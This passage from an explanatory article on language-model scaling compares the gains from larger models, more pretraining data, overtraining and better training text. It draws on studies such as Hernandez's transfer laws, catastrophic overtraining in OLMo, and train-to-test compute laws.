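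T5-11B beat GPT-3's few-shot score after fine-tuning on far more labelled data. ALBERT equalled that score with the same number of labelled examples as GPT-3, but it also needed fine-tuning for each task. T0 came closest to how GPT-3 is used, because it performed new tasks with no examples and no further training, although it had first been trained on many other tasks. None of these smaller models equalled GPT-3 in pretraining loss, or in few-shot score after pretraining alone. Task-specific or multitask training made up for their smaller size, but a larger model can be trained that way too. Brown and colleagues didn't fine-tune GPT-3, and the FLAN results suggest that fine-tuning would have improved it a lot.

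Newer small models do much better on the same tests. The smaller of the converted Gemma 2 models came close to T5-11B's SuperGLUE score, though on only seven of the eight tasks. The original Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 65.7 on TriviaQA before any instruction training, slightly ahead of zero-shot GPT-3. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored only 51.6 even with 64 examples, though the Gemma and GPT-3 test settings may differ. Task-specific training does not explain the Gemma 3 result, so better pretraining, more text or both must have made up for the model's smaller size.

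## Does fine-tuning gain more from a larger model or from more pretraining data?

In the most direct comparison so far, by Google researchers, doubling a model's size improved its fine-tuned performance more than doubling its pretraining data did. Extra pretraining data helps least when a developer already has plenty of task data, and very long pretraining has made some small models worse after fine-tuning. However, the largest model in these experiments has only 16 billion parameters, and many have about 1 billion.

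### How much task data is pretraining worth?

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much task data pretraining replaces. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random parameters, while others first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this the *effective data transferred*, D_T.

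One model with 40 million parameters, for example, had only 300,000 characters of Python for fine-tuning. Its pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times that amount. Across their experiments, the effective data transferred followed a power law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. (These exponents are unrelated to the α and β of the additive law.) The fit is approximate. For the model with 40 million parameters, it gives a multiple of about 475 instead of 1,000.

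The two exponents determine how much more fine-tuning data has the same effect as a larger model. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the effective data transferred by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Because effective data transferred grows as D_F^0.18, getting the same increase from fine-tuning data takes 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 130, times as much data. Hernandez and colleagues round the ratio of the exponents to 2, which gives their rule that a tenfold larger model has the same effect as about 100 times the fine-tuning data.

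The rule holds only when task data are scarce. D_T compares a pretrained model with a model of the same size trained from scratch, so two models of different sizes can have the same D_T and different losses. But when data are the bottleneck, models of different sizes trained from scratch on the same data reach about the same loss, so equal D_T means roughly equal loss. Hernandez and colleagues set the limit at 10% of the Python data a model would need to get within 1% of its best possible loss. Above that limit, the formula no longer fits well.

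When half the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, and so more closely related to Python, β stayed at 0.38 but α fell to 0.096. By the same calculation, making the model ten times larger is equivalent to using about 9,000 times as much fine-tuning data, because extra Python adds so little to what the model has already learned.

Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of the model and the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, but not the amount of pretraining text, so a developer can't use their rule to decide whether to build a larger model or pretrain a small one for longer.

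"Scaling Laws for Transfer" also uses its formula for a speculative estimate of few-shot prompting, treating examples in the prompt as if they were fine-tuning data. For a model of GPT-3's size, pretraining on text would be worth 370 million characters of Python with almost no examples, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8. This estimate applies the formula to a model 100 times larger than those tested, and to 100,000 times less fine-tuning data.

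### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining made the smallest models worse when there was plenty of Python to train on. Models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of code. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data they should have needed to get close to their best loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*. They suggest that pretraining can leave the parameters at a bad starting point that later training struggles to change.

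Ossification may be partly due to the training settings. The experiments used learning rates that OpenAI had chosen for training on text from scratch, and the researchers did not test whether better tuning would remove the problem. They also warn that large models might behave differently. Few developers have enough task data for ossification to matter, since most tasks have thousands of examples rather than hundreds of millions of characters.

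### Model size against pretraining data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, varied both model size and pretraining data. They pretrained decoder-only models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on text in two languages, then fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese, or to summarise news articles. They compared three fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *Prompt tuning* trains only a short list of numbers placed in front of the input.

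Their law for the loss after fine-tuning multiplies the two factors instead of adding them:

L = A / (X^α × D_F^β) + E

X is either the number of parameters or the number of pretraining tokens, and D_F is now the number of fine-tuning examples. In the multiplicative form, doubling X cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage no matter how much fine-tuning data there is. This form predicted held-out results only slightly better on average than an additive one, and the two were about equal for pretraining data on the German task.

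| Task | Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for pretraining tokens | Exponent for fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Full | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| English to German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.081 |
| English to German | Prompt tuning | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.051 |
| English to Chinese | Full | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| English to Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| English to Chinese | Prompt tuning | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
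| Summarisation | Full | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.03 |
| Summarisation | Prompt tuning | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.025 |

In all nine rows, the exponent for model size is 1.4 to 2.5 times the exponent for pretraining data. With full fine-tuning on German, doubling the model's size cuts the reducible loss by 30%, while doubling its pretraining text cuts it by 14%. For summarisation with LoRA, the same doublings cut it by only 7% and 5%.

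These exponents also let us compare the benefit of a larger model with that of more fine-tuning data. With full fine-tuning, doubling the model's size helps as much as using 5 to 11 times as many examples, depending on the task. The Python experiments imply a factor of about 4, which is fairly close for such a different task. With LoRA, extra examples help so little that on the Chinese task a model half the size would need over 5,000 times as many to match the larger one.

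As with T5, the comparison favours size partly because the model had already been trained on a lot of text for its size. Zhang and colleagues varied the pretraining text only for their smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 84 to 283 tokens per parameter. Over the ranges used for the German fits, the refitted additive law predicts that each doubling of size lowers the pretraining loss by 0.061 on average, and each doubling of text by 0.043. The ratio of these, 1.4, is at the bottom of the range in the table. So fine-tuning may favour size somewhat more than pretraining does, but much of size's advantage would appear in the pretraining loss too.

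The largest exponent in the table, 0.52, is the least convincing because, for full fine-tuning on German, the correlation between lower loss and better translations across model sizes was only 0.18, compared with above 0.75 in nearly all the other settings. The laws also predicted the 16-billion-parameter model poorly on the Chinese task, especially with LoRA and prompt tuning, perhaps because its pretraining had been unstable.

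Zhang and colleagues caution that translation and summarisation allow little variation in the answer, and that creative writing might gain more from large and varied pretraining data. They also found that full fine-tuning usually made the model worse at few-shot prompting, while LoRA and prompt tuning preserved most of that ability.

### When extra pretraining text adds little

The value of more pretraining also depends on how much task data the developer has. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of text, then fine-tuned it to translate from English into German, French or Romanian. They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that the model's output shares with a reference translation. Extra pretraining raised the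 score most when the fine-tuning set was small. With the full sets, which ranged from 312 million to 21 billion tokens, it hardly changed the score, and a model with no pretraining did almost as well.

The languages in the pretraining text mattered too. When a model pretrained on English, German or Romanian alone was fine-tuned to translate into French, more pretraining eventually lowered or destabilised its BLEU score. Pretraining on French alone did not, possibly because French is the language the model has to write. The fine-tuned model's loss on the translation data kept falling in every case, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the extra text was helping. English-only pretraining caused no decline, however, when the model was fine-tuned to translate into German or Romanian.

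Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, separates the part of the loss that more pretraining can remove from the part that it can't. At Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Barnett fitted this law:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. As p grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving only G, which Barnett calls the *transfer gap*. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce G's contribution to the loss.

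Barnett took checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned them on five kinds of text. The last two columns below show the results of applying the fitted law to the final checkpoint, which had been trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Fine-tuning text | Transfer gap | Cut in reducible loss from doubling pretraining | Cut from doubling fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
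| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 3% | 8% |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 6% | 10% |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.6% | 15% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 8% | 4% |

More pretraining beats more fine-tuning data only for the mathematics papers. The encyclopedia describes people in a fictional universe, and ordinary text can't teach a model those facts. The cat genome's small transfer gap is misleading, because the sequence has little learnable structure and most of its loss is irreducible. The fine-tuning sets were also tiny, at most 1,100 tokens, so doubling them would take very few extra tokens compared with doubling the pretraining data. Barnett did not vary model size but speculates that larger models have smaller transfer gaps, which would help explain why pretraining works so well for them.

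A related idea explains why the first few hundred examples sometimes seem to do nothing. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on 200 to 1.6 million examples. The loss fell slowly at first and then settled into the usual power law. They fitted it with

L = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

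D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and D_l is the *pre-learned data size*, which represents what the model already knows about the task. While D^β is small compared with D_l, adding examples barely changes their sum. This law's typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for an ordinary power law.

Either a larger model or more relevant pretraining text could raise D_l, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Size alone is a poor guide when choosing among existing models. Parameter count correlated weakly with performance after fine-tuning, because the 30 models also differed in architecture, pretraining text and training method.

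### Can longer pretraining do harm?

In all of these laws, more pretraining either helps or has no effect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where it hurt. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and gave each the same *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on requests and good answers. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

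Before instruction tuning, the model improved steadily with more pretraining text. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. The decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter.

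Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining* and attribute it to growing fragility. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Extra text helps early in pretraining, when the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but hurts later, when the added fragility outweighs the improvement.

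They also prove a version of this for a simple linear network that learns patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern lowers the loss by the square of the pattern's strength, but adding noise afterward raises the loss in proportion to that strength. For a weak enough pattern, the increase is larger than the reduction, so learning it makes the network worse once noise is added.

Fine-tuning the small language models gave similar results. For some tasks, long pretraining eventually worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning, and for two classification tasks it worsened performance on the task itself. A lower fine-tuning learning rate limits the damage because it changes the parameters less, but it can prevent the model from learning the task properly.

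### Is the learning rate to blame?

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the amount of text is only part of the cause and points to the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining. A lower rate lets the model settle where the loss is *sharp*, meaning that it rises steeply when the parameters move slightly. In simple gradient descent, sharpness climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so halving the rate doubles the sharpness that training can reach. Fine-tuning then moves the model out of this sharp region and erases more of what it knew.

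Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. While the rate was constant, the model's estimated sharpness stayed flat even as the number of training tokens grew. Once the rate fell, sharpness and the amount the model forgot in fine-tuning both rose quickly. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

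Learning-rate decay can't easily explain everything Springer and colleagues saw. In their experiments on small models, every run ended with a learning rate of zero, yet the longer runs were more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so both explanations may be partly right.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a remedy by keeping the learning rate constant until the end of pretraining. After instruction tuning, their 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 points higher than the best model trained with decay, and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 points higher. They report that the advantage also holds for models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

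By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining loss was 0.127 higher without decay, a difference about four times the reduction that the additive law predicts from doubling GPT-3's training text. As in Tay and colleagues' comparison of T5 designs, a lower pretraining loss did not mean a better fine-tuned model.

Other remedies leave the schedule alone or change it less. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduces the decline in OLMo-1B with ordinary instruction tuning. Mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning reduced the decline, as did shifting gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning. According to Rofin and colleagues, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that controlling sharpness during pretraining also reduces forgetting. If these methods work at larger scales, the harm from long pretraining is avoidable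 and does not firmly limit how much text a small model can use.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning at equal compute

Developers now often follow instruction tuning with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared models with 1 and 4 billion parameters through both stages. They pretrained the models on web text, then on 50 billion tokens that were mostly mathematics, and finally trained them on maths questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. The other reasoning tests cover code, logic, tables and common sense.

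| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Maths, after fine-tuning | Maths, after reinforcement learning | Other reasoning, after fine-tuning | Other reasoning, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 | 23.8 | 28.2 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 28.2 |
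| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

The small model pretrained on 320 billion tokens did better at maths than the large one pretrained on 80 billion, with the same pretraining compute. Counting the 50 billion extra tokens, the large model had used about 40% more compute. The additive law predicts a lower pretraining loss for the large model, since 80 billion tokens is the compute-optimal amount for its 4 billion parameters.

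With 160 billion tokens, however, the larger model's maths score nearly doubled, while quadrupling the small model's text from 80 to 320 billion tokens added only 2 points. Qi and colleagues conclude that a larger model helps only after enough pretraining. A jump this large between two single runs could also mean that the weaker one went wrong. At 80 billion tokens, the larger model scored below a model a quarter of its size trained on as much text, which is hard to explain by a lack of data alone.

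Reinforcement learning raised every model's maths score by 4 to 6 points and did not change which size was ahead. When Qi and colleagues extended this training, the models solved a smaller share of problems at least once in 16 attempts, but a larger share of their answers to solvable problems were correct. They infer that this training mainly made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

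### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how much text the models had already processed when the researchers gave them more.

| Study | Parameters | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Effect of more text after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isik and colleagues | 3 billion | Up to about 45 | Better translation, unless task data are ample or the languages match poorly |
| Barnett | 2.8 billion | Up to 107 | Lower loss, by an amount that depends on the task |
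| Zhang and colleagues | 1 billion | 84 to 283 | Lower loss, but less so than from a larger model |
| Qi and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 to 320 | Little gain after 80, and some reasoning scores fall after 160 |
| Springer and colleagues | 7 billion | Up to about 430 | No harm found |
| Springer and colleagues | 1 billion | Up to 3,000 | Lower scores after about 2,500 |

The ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't fully explain when scores begin to fall. The decline began at 160 tokens per parameter in one study of billion-parameter models and at 2,500 in another. The models in the first study had more opportunity to forget because they were trained heavily on mathematics before being tested on other kinds of reasoning.

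The answer also depends on which tasks are measured. Zhang and colleagues' exponents describe loss on the task the model was fine-tuned for, while OLMo-1B declined mostly on other tasks, where it had to retain what it learned in pretraining. More pretraining data might therefore help a company that wants a translation system, even if the same data would make a general assistant worse.

Four of the five studies in the table also used checkpoints saved during a single pretraining run, at least for their larger models. As in Kaplan and colleagues' runs, an early checkpoint has a higher loss because its learning-rate schedule is unfinished, which makes further pretraining look more valuable than it is. But the high learning rate may also leave the checkpoint easier to fine-tune, which would make further pretraining look less valuable. Qi and colleagues avoided both effects by completing the schedule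 in every run, and their small model still gained little from text beyond 80 tokens per parameter.

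## How good can a small model become when it is trained far past the compute-optimal point?

Developers now routinely train small models on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, although the compute-optimal ratio is about 20. This *overtraining* keeps lowering the loss, but by less and less. Under the refitted additive law, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, should have about the same loss as a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters. Some recent small models do better than the law predicts for their size, however much text they are trained on, probably because their developers used better text and help from larger models.

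### Paying for training and for use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the compute for running a model to the compute for training it:

Total compute = 6ND + 2NT

T is the number of tokens the model processes in use, in both questions and answers. For any chosen loss, they look for the N and D that minimize this total.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to run the model on 2 trillion tokens. With DeepMind's original constants, which Sardana and colleagues use, the 13-billion-parameter model needs about 620 billion training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.3 trillion to reach the same loss. The smaller model takes about 8 × 10²¹ more operations to train but 2.4 × 10²² fewer to run, and Sardana and colleagues estimate that it saves 17% of the total computation.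 With the refitted constants, the saving is about 28%, because compute-optimal training then takes fewer tokens and running the model makes up more of the total.

The best size depends on the exchange rate s, the percentage of extra tokens that makes up for removing 1% of the parameters. Removing that 1% saves 1% of the total compute, but training on the extra tokens uses some of it up again. The two effects cancel when

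s = 1 + T/(3D)

If nobody uses the model, s is 1, which is the compute-optimal point. If the model processes three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, s is 2. Under the refitted law, the best model then has 45% of the compute-optimal size and trains on 3.1 times as many tokens, or roughly 140 tokens per parameter.

Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because chips are much less efficient when a model writes its answer one token at a time than when it is being trained. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips use 1% of their capacity when generating text, compared with 50% in training. With 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters takes 1.3% more operations in total than the model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality.

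Memory can be the most important constraint on which model to use. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the memory needed to store Google's Gemma 3 models at 16 bits per parameter as 8 gigabytes for the version with 4 billion parameters and 54 gigabytes for the one with 27 billion. Only the smaller one fits in an ordinary laptop's memory without compression.

### Several attempts at each question

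Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each question once, but a developer can let it try several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, called *pass@k*, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10%, ten attempts include at least one right answer 65% of the time. A small model is less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it can make more attempts with the same compute.

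Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, turn this into what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They fix one budget for training, 6ND, and another for use, 2Nk, which is the compute for k attempts per token of answer. Their first law adds a term to the additive one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a set of questions. With a fixed inference compute budget, doubling the model's size halves the number of samples, k, so the last term grows with the parameter count, N. This new penalty on size shifts the best model toward fewer parameters and more training tokens.

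Their second law predicts pass@k directly. Putting the average success rate into the pass@k formula would overestimate the result, because extra attempts help little on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Roberts and colleagues therefore model how success rates vary between questions, and let both the average and the spread depend on the loss. Under both laws, developers who plan to use repeated attempts should train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

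To test the laws, they took 85 models from Porian and colleagues' study of compute-optimal training and trained 21 smaller, heavily overtrained ones. The models ranged from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Laws fitted to the 85 models predicted the overtrained models' results with errors of 2.8% and 8.4%. The table compares the pass@k scores, in percent, of the best model of each kind at equal training compute and equal inference budget.

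| Task | Best overtrained model | Its size | Best conventional model | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9 | 37 million | 27.3 | 455 million |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6 | 84 million | 5.8 | 901 million |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9 | 37 million | 18.4 | 901 million |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2 | 37 million | 0.22 | 611 million |
| SciQ, after fine-tuning | 56.1 | 149 million | 29.0 | 901 million |

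This budget allows 27 attempts from a model with 37 million parameters but only one from a model with 901 million. The small model's training budget covers about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. The overtrained models kept their lead after fine-tuning, although the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat. That drop is consistent with Springer and colleagues' finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

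Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so the advantage is useful only when there is a way to identify the right answer. A programmer can run tests on code, but someone asking for an unfamiliar fact can't tell which of 27 answers to believe. The baseline also looks weak on some tasks. By the 6ND rule, the conventional 901-million-parameter model had only about 5 training tokens per parameter, well below the usual recommendation. The forecasts for large budgets extrapolate from models with fewer than a billion parameters.

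### Does the loss keep falling as predicted?

These calculations depend on scaling laws that researchers fitted mostly to models trained on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested whether the laws hold above that ratio. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three sets of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

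They rewrote the additive law in terms of training compute C and the tokens-per-parameter ratio M. If the exponents for parameters and data are equal, substituting N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6) gives

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. Overtraining changes the part in brackets but not the power of C. Each tenfold increase in compute should therefore cut the reducible loss by the same percentage at any ratio, and the measured losses followed this pattern closely. With α at 0.35 and a best ratio of 20, the formula implies that a model trained at a ratio of 640 needs about 2.7 times the compute-optimal amount of compute to reach the same loss.

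Gadre and colleagues fitted this law to five small models, one of them overtrained, and used it to predict the loss of two much larger runs. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the real loss. One run trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. The other trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

They also predicted the average error rate on 17 benchmarks from the loss, and were off by 3.6% for the overtrained model and 0.05% for the larger one. The 0.05% was partly luck, since it rose to 10.64% when they left one mid-sized model out of the fit. Predictions for single benchmarks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, they missed the larger model's error rate by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. A small model had also already done clearly better than guessing on all 17 benchmarks.

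Sardana and colleagues went further, training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving in both loss and average benchmark score at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones were still improving at the highest ratios tested, up to 1,000. This is compatible with a floor on model size, since a model can keep improving without ever reaching its lowest possible loss. However, a scaling law fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of more text, and no version of the law fitted the smallest model's longest runs well.

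The two studies are compatible, because Gadre and colleagues included an overtrained model in their fit and stopped at a much lower ratio of tokens to parameters. Together they suggest that overtraining works reliably up to several hundred tokens per parameter, and that calculations for ratios in the thousands, including those for Llama 3 8B, are probably too favourable to small models.

### Overtraining in practice

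The table below shows how far past the compute-optimal point developers have trained their models. Sardana and colleagues give the token counts for Meta's Llama models, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives those for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. The rest come from the developers' own reports: *Gemma* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and *It's All Training* (2026), which introduces Baguettotron.

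| Model | Year of release or report | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 |
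| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 |
| Index-1.9B | 2026 | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1,500 |
| Baguettotron | 2026 | 0.6 billion | 160 billion | 260 |

The smallest Qwen3 model was trained at 3,000 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, far outside the range of the experiments above. Baguettotron is an exception to the trend toward longer training, and it was trained only on text written by other models.

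Llama 3 8B illustrates the effect of a high ratio of training tokens to parameters. By the refitted law, it has a parameter term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.032. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss would have 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens. Llama 3 8B took 5.5 times as much compute to train as that model would, but it needs less than a quarter as much to process each token in use. Meta's choice would minimize total operations for this predicted loss if users ran about 190 trillion tokens through the model. A much smaller volume would justify the choice if chips were as inefficient at generating text as Sardana and colleagues assume.

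More text of the same kind would add little. Even an unlimited amount could lower the predicted loss by only 0.032, whereas doubling the parameters and keeping the 15 trillion tokens would lower it by 0.037.

### Small and large models trained on the same text

Comparing a new small model with an old large one mixes the effect of data with the effect of several years of better methods. Comparing models from one family avoids much of this problem. The Qwen team trained every size of Qwen3 on the same 36 trillion tokens, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists scores for three of the sizes after fine-tuning. On the last three tests in the table, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

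| Test | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 42.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.7 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 36.8 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (win rate on difficult requests) | 4.7 | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 78.5 |

Model size still matters after training on 36 trillion tokens, but how much depends on the test. The 4-billion-parameter model nearly matches the 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths and scores slightly higher on GPQA, but its win rate on difficult requests is less than half the larger model's.

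Later changes to the training method could matter more than a twofold difference in size. An updated 4-billion-parameter version scored 69.6 on MMLU-Pro and 81.3 on AIME, well above the original 8-billion-parameter model.

The larger Qwen3 models also used more training compute, in proportion to their size. Llama 3 8B and the older Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, allow a comparison at nearly equal compute. By the 6ND rule, training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3 8B and 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2 70B performed better, even though Llama 3 had better data and training methods. Llama 3 8B is much cheaper to run, but this result suggests that it was not the best model that amount of training compute could produce.

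### More text or better text?

From one generation to the next, small models have improved faster than the extra text can explain. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen3 base models, which have had only pretraining, perform about as well at 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters as the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. Qwen3 had twice as many training tokens, but that alone doesn't explain how its models matched others about twice their size.

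The refitted additive law rules this out, so something other than the number of tokens must have changed. In four of the five pairs, the smaller model is too small to match the older one with any amount of similar text. In the fifth pair, 32 billion against 72 billion, doubling the text is far from enough. DeepMind's original constants favor small models more, but even under them the 4-billion-parameter model would have needed about 330 trillion tokens to match its predecessor.

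The Qwen team did change the text. They extracted trillions of tokens from PDF documents, used older Qwen models to generate textbooks, exercises and code, and labelled over 30 trillion tokens by subject and educational value to choose a better mix. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter model by 7 points on MMLU-Pro but trailed it by 2 on the original MMLU.

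Google's models also improved without more training text. After fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B scored 75.6 on MATH, a test of competition problems, while the older Gemma 2 27B scored 55.6, even though it has nearly seven times the parameters and was trained on about three times as many tokens. The older model still led on MMLU-Pro, 56.9 to 43.6, and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, 9.2 to 4.0. Better training for maths explains this pattern more easily than the idea that data can replace size in general.

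*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much such choices matter across 92 open base models. It compared two statistical models for predicting benchmark scores, one using only parameter and token counts and the other also using details of each model's design and training text. On MMLU, always guessing the median score gives an average error of 12.3 points. Using parameters and tokens reduces the error to 4.0 points, and adding the other details reduces it to 3.5. Those details help more on LAMBADA, reducing the error from 9.5 to 6.9. Across all the tests, they reduce the error by 3% to 28%.

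Most of the useful details concerned the training text. Models with more code in their training text wrote better programs, but above about 20% to 25% code they did worse on language tests. Liu and colleagues largely confirmed this with new training runs at 460 million parameters. Their main comparison is observational and probably understates how much training recipes matter. Newer models tend to have both more tokens and better recipes, so a prediction based only on token count can already reflect some of the improvement from better recipes.

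Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters for a controlled study, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 versions of a web data set, 14 by filtering or removing duplicates and 9 by having a language model rewrite pages as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Changing the text altered every constant in the scaling law, including both exponents, so their results don't fit a simple adjustment that counts good text as more tokens.

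The best split between parameters and data therefore changed too. With light filtering, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.48, close to DeepMind's result. With offensive pages, garbled text and duplicates removed, it grew only as about C^0.31, which favours smaller models and more tokens. DeepSeek had instead reported that better text favours larger models. At the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model from 2024, the recommended number of tokens per parameter differed between data sets by a factor of up to 182.

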